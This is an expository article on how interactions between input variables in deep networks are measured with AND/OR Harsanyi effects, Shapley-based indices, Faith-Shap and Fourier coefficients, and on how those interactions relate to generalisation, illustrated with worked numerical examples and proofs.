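# Which interactions between input variables a deep network encodes, and how they relate to generalisation

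## What an interaction between inputs is, and why it might bear on generalisation

A deep neural network (DNN) is a function with a very large number of parameters, which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of examples. Its output usually depends on parts of the input in combination. An interaction between input variables is the part of the output that depends on several of them jointly and can't be written as a sum of their separate effects. Some researchers study interactions to explain single predictions. Others hope to use them to explain generalisation, which is how well a network does on examples that were not in its training data.

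In film reviews, the effect of "not" on sentiment depends on the word it negates. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) gives "good" a sentiment score of 0.556. Most negating expressions lower a positive word's score by 0.8 to 1.0 points and raise a negative word's score by 0.7 to 0.9. "Not" would therefore need a score of about −0.9 next to "good" and about +0.8 next to "bad", so no single score works for both. *Thumbs up?*, an early paper on classifying film reviews, describes a manual workaround, which is to tag every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark so that "good" after "not" counts as a different word from "good" alone.

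A neural network normally gets no such tags and has to learn the combination from examples. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, gave the sentence "this movie was not bad" to two networks. A pre-trained language model classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In the language model, "not bad" had a positive joint effect, even though "bad" is a negative word. In the smaller network, the joint effects were mostly negative, for pairs such as "movie bad". Scores for single words would not show this difference between the networks.

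### Probing a network by masking

To find interactions, researchers mask parts of an input and record how the output changes. They first divide the input into input variables, each treated as a single unit, such as words or phrases in a text, patches of an image, or columns of a table. They mask a variable by replacing it with a baseline value, a fixed value meant to carry no information.

The choice of baseline value depends on the data. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) usually uses the variable's mean over all samples. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces a word with a special mask token and an image patch with the average colour of all the images, though a network can still react to a patch of that colour. For three-dimensional objects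 made of points, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) moves the points of a masked part to the centre of the object.

An input with n variables, each either visible or masked, has 2^n versions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", whose six words give 64 versions. Masking "never" turns the sentiment score from positive to negative. Methods that score words one at a time give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", even though "fails" is usually a negative word.

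Ten variables give 1,024 versions and twenty give more than a million, so experiments that run every version keep n small. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues divide an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, use the ten most active as input variables, and leave the other fifteen visible throughout. Their experiments therefore cannot identify interactions that involve any of those fifteen. Kang and colleagues work with up to about 1,000 variables, but they run only a designed sample of the masks and estimate the rest.

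The researcher runs every version through the network and gets one number for each, the masked output v(S), where S is the set of variables left visible. A classifier has an output for each class, so the researcher has to choose which quantity to use as v(S). The usual choice is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about +2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The two networks that read "this movie was not bad" have log-odds of roughly +4.0 and −3.7 for "positive". For a language model, v(S) is usually the log-odds of the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the model predicts. When the model writes a longer answer, Kang and colleagues instead measure how probable the original answer remains after parts of the prompt are removed.

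Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network classifies the review "not good". Its log-odds of "positive" are 0 with both words masked, +2 with only "good" visible, −0.5 with only "not" visible, and −1.5 with both visible. The separate effects add up to +1.5, so the interaction between the two words is the difference between the actual output and that sum, −3. With more than two variables, there are several ways to divide such differences among the possible sets of variables, and measures of interaction differ in how they do it.

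### AND, OR, order and salience

The negation example is an AND interaction, because its effect enters the output only when every variable in the set is present. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, illustrate this with three patches of a dog photograph that show the nose, the tongue and a cheek. Together they form a snout and push the output towards "dog", and masking any one of them removes the effect. An OR interaction takes effect when at least one variable in its set is present. In the same photograph, two patches show spotted fur, and either is enough to trigger a "speckles" effect. This is also a joint effect, because the second patch adds nothing once the first is visible, whereas adding up the patches' separate effects would count the speckles twice.

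The order of an interaction is the number of variables in its set. The snout has order 3. The phrase "raining cats and dogs", which *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) uses as an example of words that jointly mean heavy rain, has order 4. (One measure, the multi-order interaction, uses "order" for something else, the number of other variables present as context.)

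The order of an interaction does not measure how difficult a pattern is for a person to recognise. Zhou and colleagues compare a small ball in an image with a large one. A person finds both equally easy to recognise, but if every pixel is an input variable, the large ball involves far more variables. Order also depends on how the researcher divides the input, so an interaction is "low-order" only relative to a particular division. If a single patch had covered the dog's whole snout, the same pattern would have had order 1.

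Many of the possible interactions may have effects close to zero, so researchers call an interaction salient only if its absolute effect exceeds a threshold. A count of salient interactions therefore means little unless the threshold is also reported. There is no agreed threshold. Zhou and colleagues use 5% of the largest interaction effect found in the sample. Ren and colleagues use 3% of the average change in output between the fully masked and the fully visible input, and Zhang and colleagues use 2% of that change.

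### Why interactions, and their order, might matter for new data

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying and Analyzing the Generalization Power of a DNN* that a network generalises as well as its interactions do, because its output is the sum of their effects. In their example, a bird species classifier has an interaction between red features and a long beak, which pushes the output towards "flamingo". If the same combination appears in new photographs and pushes the output the same way, it helps there too. The argument assumes that these interactions are what the network actually uses, which many critics would not accept.

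Order matters because the more patterns a rule requires together, the fewer training examples contain them all. Suppose several patch patterns each appear in half of all images, independently of one another. Among 10,000 training images, a given pair appears together in about 2,500, and a given set of eight in about 39. The network can learn about the eight together only from those 39 images, so a few mislabelled or unusual ones could change what it learns.

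There are also far more large sets of variables than small ones. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020), written independently of the Shanghai group behind much of this research, starts from this count. N variables have "N choose k" possible sets of size k, so 25 variables give 300 pairs and 1,081,575 sets of eight. If one set in twenty looked useful by chance, there would be 15 spurious pairs and about 54,000 spurious sets of eight. A network flexible enough to use any of them has many opportunities to fit chance patterns in the training data.

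It is less clear how far this carries over to real data, where variables such as image patches are not independent. Eyes, a nose and a mouth nearly always appear together, so an interaction among eight patches of a face may have almost as many supporting images as an interaction among two. Some tasks also need high-order rules, and a network that avoided them would get those tasks wrong. The standard example is parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of "on" variables in a set is odd or even. If the inputs are uniformly random, any smaller selection of these variables carries no information about the answer. Such rules are slow to learn, though. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites earlier work in which standard networks needed about n^O(k) training steps to learn a parity of k variables out of n, so the exponent grows with k.

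### Two kinds of new data

"Generalisation" covers two situations that need separate treatment. In the first, the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. A researcher sets aside some examples before training, such as every tenth photograph in a collection, and tests the network on them afterwards. The common measure is the loss gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. With a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.40, the gap is 0.35, which is a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted peculiarities of its training examples. A small gap alone does not show that a network is good, because an untrained network also has a gap close to zero, with both losses high.

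In the second situation, the new data are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. For example, a flamingo classifier trained on adult birds might be tested on grey chicks. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines generalisation in this setting formally. A learning algorithm that receives m examples from a distribution μ1 generalises to another distribution μ2 if its expected loss on an example from μ2 stays below some ε. If μ1 and μ2 are the same, this is the ordinary held-out case.

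One of their examples shows why success in the first situation need not carry over to the second. Three voters each vote +1 or −1, and the network has to output the majority. In the training data, voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1, which leaves six of the eight possible patterns. The majority function can be written as the polynomial (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3) / 2, which contains a product of all three votes. But the function (x1 + x2 + 2x3 − x1x3 − x2x3) / 2, which has no product of more than two votes, gives the same answer on all six patterns. The two functions differ on the missing patterns. For example, when voters 1 and 2 vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, the majority is −1 but the second function gives +1.

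Held-out data from the training distribution cannot distinguish these functions. Both have zero training loss, zero test loss and therefore zero loss gap, but one is wrong about an election that could easily happen. Here the wrong function is the one with the smaller products, so preferring simple interactions does not guarantee good behaviour out of distribution.

### Who disagrees, and about what

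Three main points are in dispute. The first is whether a short list of interactions shows what a network computes or only reproduces its outputs when inputs are masked. The second is whether interactions among few variables generalise to held-out data better than interactions among many. The third is whether the interactions a network encodes predict its behaviour on out-of-distribution data.

The most ambitious position comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which also produced the work of Zhou, Ren, Cheng, He and their colleagues. The group holds that how a trained network handles an input amounts to a small number of AND and OR interactions, which one can treat as the network's basic patterns of inference or, in some of the papers, as "concepts". Zhang and colleagues concede that AND and OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" and that their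 account is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

Other researchers also look for a short description but build it from different pieces. Kang and colleagues use a Fourier transform, which writes the masked outputs as a weighted sum of parity functions, partly because this description is less sensitive to noise in the outputs than one in terms of AND. Another line of work extends the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, to pairs and larger sets of variables. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) is a recent example.

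A third body of work, mostly theoretical, studies which function a network learns when many fit the training data equally well. Abbe and colleagues argue that several kinds of network tend to learn functions of low degree, meaning functions whose terms multiply as few variables as possible. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) makes a related argument that transformers, the design behind current language models, tend to learn functions whose output seldom changes when one input flips. However, *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that such a bias can keep a transformer from learning the true function when the training inputs are noisy.

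Finally, some researchers distrust explanations fitted to a network after training, whatever components those explanations use. Ren and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned that inaccurate explanations of this kind would do harm where the stakes are high, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who called their use in medical decisions a false hope. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites a more specific complaint, that some methods produce plausible-looking maps of what mattered in an input but are insensitive to both the model and the data. Ren and colleagues accept part of the criticism, agreeing that a simpler model can match a network's outputs without using the same patterns of inference. But they argue that their interactions have further properties that together make the explanation faithful, including that few interactions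 are salient and that the same ones recur across different inputs.

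## How interactions are measured

The review "not good" has two input variables, so there is only one joint effect to measure. With three or more variables, researchers have to decide how much of the output to attribute to smaller sets of variables, and which other variables to leave unmasked during the measurement. Interaction measures differ mainly in these two choices. Most are computed from the same table of masked outputs v(S), so they depend on the baseline values and the output quantity that the researcher picked.

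A small invented example helps to compare them. An input has three variables, and a network gives these eight masked outputs:

| Visible variables | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In words, variable 1 or variable 2 is enough to raise the output to 1, and seeing all three adds another 2.

### AND interactions

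The AND interaction of a set S is the part of v(S) that no smaller set inside S accounts for. Its size is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi used in 1963 to analyse games in which players form coalitions. In the translation to networks, the input variables are the players and v(S) is the payoff of the coalition S. The formula is

I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where |S| is the number of variables in S. For a pair it gives v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which is the calculation behind the −3 for "not good". For a triple, one takes the output with all three visible, subtracts the three pairs, adds back the three single variables and subtracts the empty set.

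In the example, variables 1 and 2 have effects of 1 each and variable 3 has none. The pair {1,2} has an effect of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Once one of the two is visible, the other adds nothing, so the negative term corrects the double count. The other two pairs have no effect. The triple has an effect of 3 − 3 + 2 − 0 = 2. AND terms alone therefore describe this network with four effects: 1, 1, −1 and 2.

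These effects have the property of exact matching. For every set S, the effects of all the sets inside S add up to the masked output:

v(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of I(T)

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, give a short proof. Substitute the definition of I(T) into the sum and collect every term that contains v(L), for one particular set L inside S. That output appears once for each set T that contains L and lies inside S. Its sign is plus if T has an even number of variables beyond those in L, and minus if the number is odd. If S has r variables that L lacks, there are "r choose m" sets T with m extra variables, so the total coefficient of v(L) is

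Σ from m = 0 to r of (r choose m)(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^r

The coefficient is zero whenever r is 1 or more. When L is S itself, r is 0 and the coefficient is 1, so only v(S) remains.

The AND effects are also the only numbers with this property. The output with every variable masked determines I(∅). The outputs with one visible variable then determine the single-variable effects, and the effect of each larger set follows by subtraction.

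The proof does not depend on any property of neural networks. Any table of 2^n numbers, even one filled at random, has a set of AND effects that matches it exactly, whatever the baseline values. An exact match is therefore not evidence that a network uses these patterns. Li and Zhang (2023), two members of the Shanghai group, warn in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that the effects could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. An interesting table would have sparse effects, whereas nearly all of a random table's effects would be non-zero. The match also covers only the masked versions of one input, and a second photograph has its own table and effects.

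Computing the AND effect of a set S requires 2^|S| runs of the network, and computing all the effects among n variables requires 2^n. The arithmetic afterwards takes little compute. A program can store the outputs in a table with one entry per subset of variables, then, for each variable in turn, subtract each entry without that variable from the matching entry with it. This takes n·2^(n−1) subtractions in total, or 5,120 for ten variables.

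The AND effect of a set S is computed only from inputs in which everything outside S is masked. For a photograph divided into ten patches, every pair effect is computed from images with at least eight patches set to the baseline colour, so low-order AND effects describe how the network behaves on nearly blank inputs. Effects of equal size also differ in how many inputs they affect, depending on their order. Among the 1,024 versions of a ten-variable input, an effect of order 2 contributes to the output for 256 versions, while an effect of order 9 contributes for only two.

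### OR interactions

With N for the set of all variables and N∖T for everything outside T, the formula for an OR interaction is

I_or(S) = −Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T)

Both Ren and colleagues and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) show that this is the AND formula with the masked and visible states exchanged. The minus sign is there because an OR effect disappears only when all the variables in its set are masked, so masking them all acts like an AND pattern that removes the effect.

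The exchange also means that low-order OR effects are measured on nearly intact inputs, whereas low-order AND effects are measured on nearly blank ones. The OR effect of a pair, for example, uses the complete input, two versions that each mask a different variable of the pair, and one version that masks both.

OR effects match every masked output too, by the rule

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ over all T that share a variable with S of I_or(T)

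The proof uses a new function u(R) = v(N∖R), the output when the variables in R are masked. By the AND result, u(N∖S) is the sum of u's AND effects over all sets that share no variable with S. This equals the sum over all sets, which is u(N) = v(∅), minus the sum over sets that share at least one variable with S. Each OR effect is the negative of the corresponding AND effect of u, so the subtraction becomes the addition in the formula.

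Describing the three-variable example takes seven non-zero effects with OR effects alone, one for each non-empty set, and four with AND effects alone. A mixture of the two types needs only two. One part of the output equals 1 whenever variable 1 or 2 is visible, and the other part equals 2 only when all three variables are visible. The first part has a single OR effect, OR{1,2} = 1, and the second has a single AND effect, AND{1,2,3} = 2.

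Including OR effects means the description is no longer unique. For ten variables, Zhang and colleagues count 2^11 AND and OR effects, but there are only 2^10 masked outputs to determine them. Infinitely many mixtures match these outputs exactly, including one with no OR effects. In the example, the two-term description is the shortest, but it is no more correct than the four-term one, since both match all eight outputs. For a real network, the group searches numerically for a split that keeps the total absolute size of the effects small.

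### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley value of a variable is its average contribution when the variables become visible one after another in random order. Its contribution at each step is the change in output, v(T∪{i}) − v(T), where T holds the variables that are already visible. To extend this to pairs, researchers compare the contribution of i with and without j:

Δ_ij v(T) = v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T)

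For larger sets, Δ_S v(T) is the AND formula applied to S while the variables in T, the context, stay visible. An AND effect is the special case in which the context is empty.

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999 to average over all contexts. Their Shapley interaction index is

Sh(S) = Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of w(T) · Δ_S v(T), with w(T) = (n−|T|−|S|)! |T|! / (n−|S|+1)!

Each context's weight is the probability of drawing it by first picking a context size, with every size equally likely, and then picking a random context of that size. For a pair among ten variables, the empty context has a weight of 1/9. The closely related Banzhaf interaction index weights every context equally, so the empty context's weight is only 1/256.

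For a pair of variables i and j, the index is the Shapley value of i when j is always visible, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always masked. In the example, when variable 2 is masked, variable 1 contributes 1 with or without variable 3. When variable 2 is visible, variable 1 contributes 0 without variable 3 and 2 with it, which also averages to 1. The index for variables 1 and 2 is therefore 0, although they do interact. Their interaction is −1 without variable 3, because they overlap, and +1 with it, because they reinforce each other, and the two values cancel in the average.

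The index Sh(S) can also be written as a sum of the AND effects of all sets W that contain S, each weighted by 1/(|W|−|S|+1). For the pair {1,2}, the sum is −1 + 2/2 = 0, which shows the same cancellation.

The values also do not add up to the output. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that the Shapley values of single variables already sum to v(N) − v(∅), so the total is right only if all the interactions sum to zero. In the example, the single variables get 7/6, 7/6 and 2/3, which sum to the full output of 3. The pairs add 0, 1 and 1 and the triple adds 2, which brings the total to 7. The index therefore fails as a rule for dividing an output among sets of variables, though it may still be a reasonable measure of how much two variables change each other's contributions on average.

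Computing the exact interaction for one pair requires the network's outputs for all 2^n maskings of the n input variables, because the contexts include every subset of the remaining variables. Sampling contexts reduces the number of runs per set, but not the number of sets to measure, which grows roughly as n^d for sets of up to d variables. With 1,000 variables, there are roughly 8 trillion sets of size five.

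### Multi-order interactions and the two meanings of "order"

An average over contexts can hide a change of sign, as it did for variables 1 and 2. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, also from the Shanghai group, split the index for a pair by the size of the context:

I^(m)(i,j) = average of Δ_ij v(T) over all contexts T with exactly m variables

The ordinary index is the plain average of these values for m = 0 to n − 2. In the example, I^(0)(1,2) is −1 and I^(1)(1,2) is +1, so splitting the index by m shows two opposite effects that average to zero.

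The complete output also equals the sum of each variable's separate effect on an otherwise masked input, plus I^(m)(i,j) weighted by (n−1−m)/(n(n−1)) and summed over every ordered pair and every m. For the example, this gives 2 − 2/3 + 5/3 = 3. The weights shrink as the context grows, so a high-order value changes the output less than an equally large low-order one.

Here m, the size of the context, is the "order", whereas the order of an AND or OR interaction is the size of its own set. The difference goes deeper than an offset of two, because a context of m variables also contains all smaller contexts. The 2020 note gives the relation

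I^(m)(i,j) = Σ from p = 0 to m of (m choose p) J^(p)(i,j)

where J^(p)(i,j) is the average AND effect of the sets made up of i, j and exactly p others. A multi-order interaction is therefore a mixture of AND effects of order 2 up to m + 2.

Suppose a network with ten input variables has only one AND interaction, of size 1, between variables 1 and 2, so all AND effects of order 3 and above are zero. The multi-order interaction I^(m)(1,2) still equals 1 for every m from 0 to 8, because the pair has the same joint effect in every context. A plot of multi-order interactions would therefore show a nonzero eighth-order value, even though the network's only interaction is pairwise.

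An AND interaction of order 5 between variables 1, 2 and three others affects I^(m)(1,2) only when the context includes all three others. A random context of three variables includes them with probability 1/56, a context of six with probability 20/56, and the context of all eight remaining variables always does. The multi-order value therefore rises with m, and this rise is better evidence of larger patterns than the level of the value.

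*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) illustrates low, middle and high order with contexts of 2, 10 and 20 image patches. In such work, a "high-order interaction" is between two patches, measured with most of the image present, so claims about it cannot be compared directly with claims about AND interactions among many patches.

Middle-order interactions take the most computation to measure exactly because they have the most contexts. With 25 input variables, a pair has one context of size 0 and one of size 23, but 1,352,078 of size 11.

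### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

For single variables, four conditions determine the Shapley value uniquely. A variable's value for a sum of two functions must be the sum of its values for each function (linearity), interchangeable variables must get equal values (symmetry), a variable that contributes nothing must get a value of zero (dummy), and all values must add up to v(N) − v(∅) (efficiency). These conditions can be extended to sets of variables, but many different measures then satisfy them. Each proposal below adds a further requirement that leaves only one measure.

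Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, fix a largest set size k and require that a pure AND pattern never leaks into sets smaller than itself and smaller than k. A set with fewer than k variables gets its AND effect, Δ_S v(∅). A set with exactly k variables gets

ST(S) = (k/n) Σ over T ⊆ N∖S of Δ_S v(T) / (n−1 choose |T|)

The rule divides each AND effect of order k or higher equally among the size-k subsets of its variables. With k = 2, the triple effect of 2 in the example adds 2/3 to each of the three pairs, so {1,2} gets −1 + 2/3 = −1/3. The single variables keep 1, 1 and 0, and the total is the correct 3. The name comes from the Taylor series in calculus, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point and puts the remainder into the last term, much as this rule puts the higher-order effects into the sets of size k.

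Tsai and colleagues object that the values of smaller sets then reflect only what those sets do when no other variables are present. In their counterexample, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each member of a group of two or more adds 1 to the total, but friction within each pair reduces it by 0.1. One would expect individual values near 1 and pair values near −0.1. Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 gives every individual 0, since nobody achieves anything alone, and must therefore give every pair +0.1 for the values to sum to the total for all 11 people. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 0.

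Their own proposal, Faith-Shap, treats measurement as curve fitting. It chooses values E(T) for all sets up to size ℓ to minimise

Σ over S of μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ ℓ, of E(T))²

with weights μ(S) proportional to (n−1) / ((n choose |S|)·|S|·(n−|S|)). The fit must be exact for the fully masked and the fully visible input. Among measures of this fitted kind, it is the only one that satisfies all four conditions. In the task with 11 people it gives 0.95 to each individual and −0.091 to each pair, close to what one would expect.

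For the three-variable example with ℓ = 2, Faith-Shap gives 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 to the single variables and 0, 1 and 1 to the pairs. The sum is again 3, but pairwise terms cannot reproduce the triple effect, so the fit is off by 1/3 on each of the six partly masked inputs. Faith-Shap also gives variable 3 a negative value although that variable never lowers the output, so individual values can be hard to interpret even when the overall fit is good.

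The measured interactions also depend on the choice of μ. With ten variables, an input with one visible variable has 70 times the weight of an input with five. Tsai and colleagues also define Faith-Banzhaf, which weights all masked inputs equally but does not satisfy the efficiency axiom.

Both measures change with the size limit ℓ. When ℓ = n, they reduce to the AND effects, so a smaller limit compresses the AND description when there are too many large sets to list. Exact computation again takes 2^n runs. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orderings of the variables, and in their experiments they apply the exact formula to a few variables that a faster method has ranked as important. Faith-Shap can be estimated by regression on sampled masks, which for 20 variables means fitting 211 values when ℓ = 2 and 1,351 when ℓ = 3.

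### Fourier coefficients

The Fourier description builds the masked outputs from parity functions. The parity function of a set K is +1 if an even number of its variables are visible and −1 if the number is odd. The expansion and its coefficients are

v(S) = Σ over K of F(K) · (−1)^|S∩K|

F(K) = (1/2^n) Σ over S of (−1)^|S∩K| v(S)

where S∩K holds the variables that S and K share. Each coefficient is an average over all 2^n masked inputs, with a sign for each. F(∅) is the plain average output. Multiplying F(K) by (−2)^|K| turns it into the Banzhaf interaction index of K, so a Fourier coefficient also records a joint effect averaged over every context.

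In the example, all eight coefficients except F({1,2}) are non-zero. F({1,2}) is zero because, as with the Shapley interaction index, the overlap between variables 1 and 2 when variable 3 is absent cancels their reinforcement when it is present. The table lists the values for all the measures.

| Set | AND alone | OR alone | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | Fourier |
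|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 7/6 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7/6 | 1 | 2/3 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | −1/3 | −1/4 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | −1/4 |

The Fourier column is long, as expected for a function made of AND and OR rules. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) notes that an AND of d variables has 2^d non-zero Fourier coefficients. (The Möbius transform is the calculation that yields AND effects.) Conversely, the parity of three variables is a single Fourier term but requires eight AND terms: a constant of 1, three single effects of −2, three pair effects of 4 and a triple effect of −8. Whether a network looks sparse therefore depends partly on which kind of terms the researcher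 uses to describe it.

Parity functions, unlike AND patterns, are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over all masks. The squared coefficients, leaving out F(∅), therefore add up to the variance of the output across masks, which is 0.75 in the example. Dropping one coefficient increases the mean squared error by its square. For instance, leaving out F({1,2,3}) puts the description off by 1/4 on every masked input, so the mean squared error is 1/16. The remaining terms give the best possible fit with at most two variables per term, and Faith-Banzhaf with ℓ = 2 is the same fit rewritten in AND terms.

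Computing an exact Fourier transform takes 2^n runs of the network, as does computing the full set of AND effects, but there are faster algorithms for functions with few large coefficients.

### How noise affects the measures

A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so "noise" here means small, patternless responses to particular masked inputs that should not count as something the network has learned. Ren and colleagues model this noise as an independent random error on each masked output, with mean 0 and variance s².

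An AND effect adds and subtracts 2^|S| masked outputs. The signs do not affect the variance, because (−1)² = 1, and the variances of independent errors add up. So

Var I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of s² = 2^|S| s²

The typical error is the square root of this, which is 2s for a pair, about 5.7s for a set of five and 32s for a set of ten.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that unmasking the whole input changes a network's log-odds by 10, that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and that an interaction counts as salient if it exceeds 0.3, or 3% of the total change. An AND effect among five variables then has a typical error of 0.57. If the errors follow a normal distribution, noise alone would put about 60% of such sets above the threshold. Ten variables form 252 sets of five, so about 150 of them would look salient in a network that has no interactions of order 5.

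*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which also uses AND and OR interactions, acknowledges that small output noise may strongly affect high-order interactions. It follows a procedure that removes a small noise term from each output before computing the effects. Some of the instability researchers find in high-order interactions may therefore come from the formula used to compute them rather than from how networks learn.

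The derivation depends on the errors being independent. If similar masked inputs have similar errors, the alternating signs partly cancel the errors. An error that is the same on every output cancels completely for any non-empty set of input variables.

A Fourier coefficient combines all 2^n masked outputs but divides the sum by 2^n:

Var F(K) = (1/2^n)² · 2^n s² = s² / 2^n

The variance of a Fourier coefficient is the same for sets of every size. Part of the reduction in variance comes from scale, because the coefficients are smaller than AND effects. Multiplying them by 2^(n/2) makes the transform preserve lengths and gives each coefficient variance s², the same as a single masked output, so the Fourier transform does not amplify the noise.

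The practical advantage of Fourier coefficients depends on the size of the pattern. An AND pattern of strength c among d of the n variables has an AND effect of c, with a typical error of 2^(d/2)·s. Its Fourier coefficients have size c/2^d, with an error of s/2^(n/2). Their signal-to-noise ratio is therefore higher by a factor of 2^((n−d)/2), which is 16 for a pair among ten variables. This gain comes from averaging over the settings of the variables outside the pattern. If the pattern involves all n variables, there are none left to average over and the factor is 1, because both measures use the same 2^n outputs with the same signs, up to an overall sign and a scale factor.

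The Shapley interaction index also averages over contexts. For a pair among ten variables, its typical error is about 0.34s, compared with 2s for the pair's AND effect.

*Learning to Understand* (2024) presented a fast method for finding AND effects when only a few are non-zero. In the paper's simulations, the number of samples the method needed grew only linearly with the number of variables. Kang and colleagues, who use the Fourier transform instead, say the method fails in practice because AND patterns are not orthogonal and amplify noise.

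### Derivatives, weights and variance

Some detectors don't need a table of outputs for partly masked inputs. One is Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues used to compare the two readings of "this movie was not bad". It uses the second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs, which measures how a small change in one alters the effect of a small change in the other. The method averages this quantity along paths from the baseline to the actual input. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through, are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Applying the method to such a network requires first replacing the ReLU with a smooth function.

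AND effects are closely related to derivatives. Ren and colleagues expand the output in a Taylor series around the baseline and show that the AND effect of S is the sum of all terms that involve every variable in S and no other variable. When two variables change slightly from the baseline, the leading term of their AND effect is the second derivative times the two changes. The result assumes that the Taylor series reproduces the network's output, which again excludes plain ReLU networks.

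Neural Interaction Detection, which Michael Tsang, Dehua Cheng and Yan Liu published in 2018, finds interactions from a network's trained weights. Inputs can interact only where they feed into a common hidden unit, so the method searches for units with large weights from several inputs and a strong influence on the output. This takes little compute because the network does not have to be run on masked inputs. But the method describes the network as a whole, so it cannot explain why the network classified a particular review as positive.

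Functional ANOVA, an older statistical tool, also usually describes a whole data set. It writes a function as the sum of a constant, a term for each variable, a term for each pair of variables, and so on. Each term averages to zero over any one of its variables. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the output equals the sum of the variances of the terms, and the variance of a pair's term measures how strongly that pair interacts across the data. When the data are random masks that leave each variable visible half of the time, the functional ANOVA of v is its Fourier expansion.

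When inputs are correlated, the result depends on how one averages out the missing variables. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) analyses this dependence for the Shapley-Taylor index. If the missing values are drawn without regard to the visible ones, a variable that the model ignores gets no effect. Drawing values that are plausible given the visible ones avoids odd combinations, such as a beak on an otherwise empty background, but it can give an ignored variable an effect because that variable helps to predict one that the model uses.

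## The case that networks encode a few AND and OR interactions

Exact matching holds for any table of masked outputs, so the group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University bases its case on trained networks, where only a few of the effects are large and the large ones often recur across inputs and networks. The group has also published theorems to explain why so few effects are large. It did all of these experiments and proofs itself.

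### From a network to a list of interactions

Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, illustrate the procedure with BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine". They first run BERT on all 64 masked versions of the sentence and record the log-odds. For longer inputs, the group usually picks eight to ten words or patches as variables and leaves everything else visible.

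The next step divides each masked output into a part for AND effects and a part for OR effects:

v_and(S) = 0.5 v(S) + g(S)

v_or(S) = 0.5 v(S) − g(S)

The two parts add up to v(S) for any g(S). The AND formula turns the first part into AND effects, and the OR formula turns the second into OR effects. With ten variables there are 1,024 values of g to choose. The group looks for the g that minimises

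Σ over S of |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|

Statisticians use the same kind of penalty in a method called LASSO because it tends to push many values to exactly zero. The program starts from an initial g, then repeatedly computes the effects and adjusts g to lower the sum until the sum stops falling.

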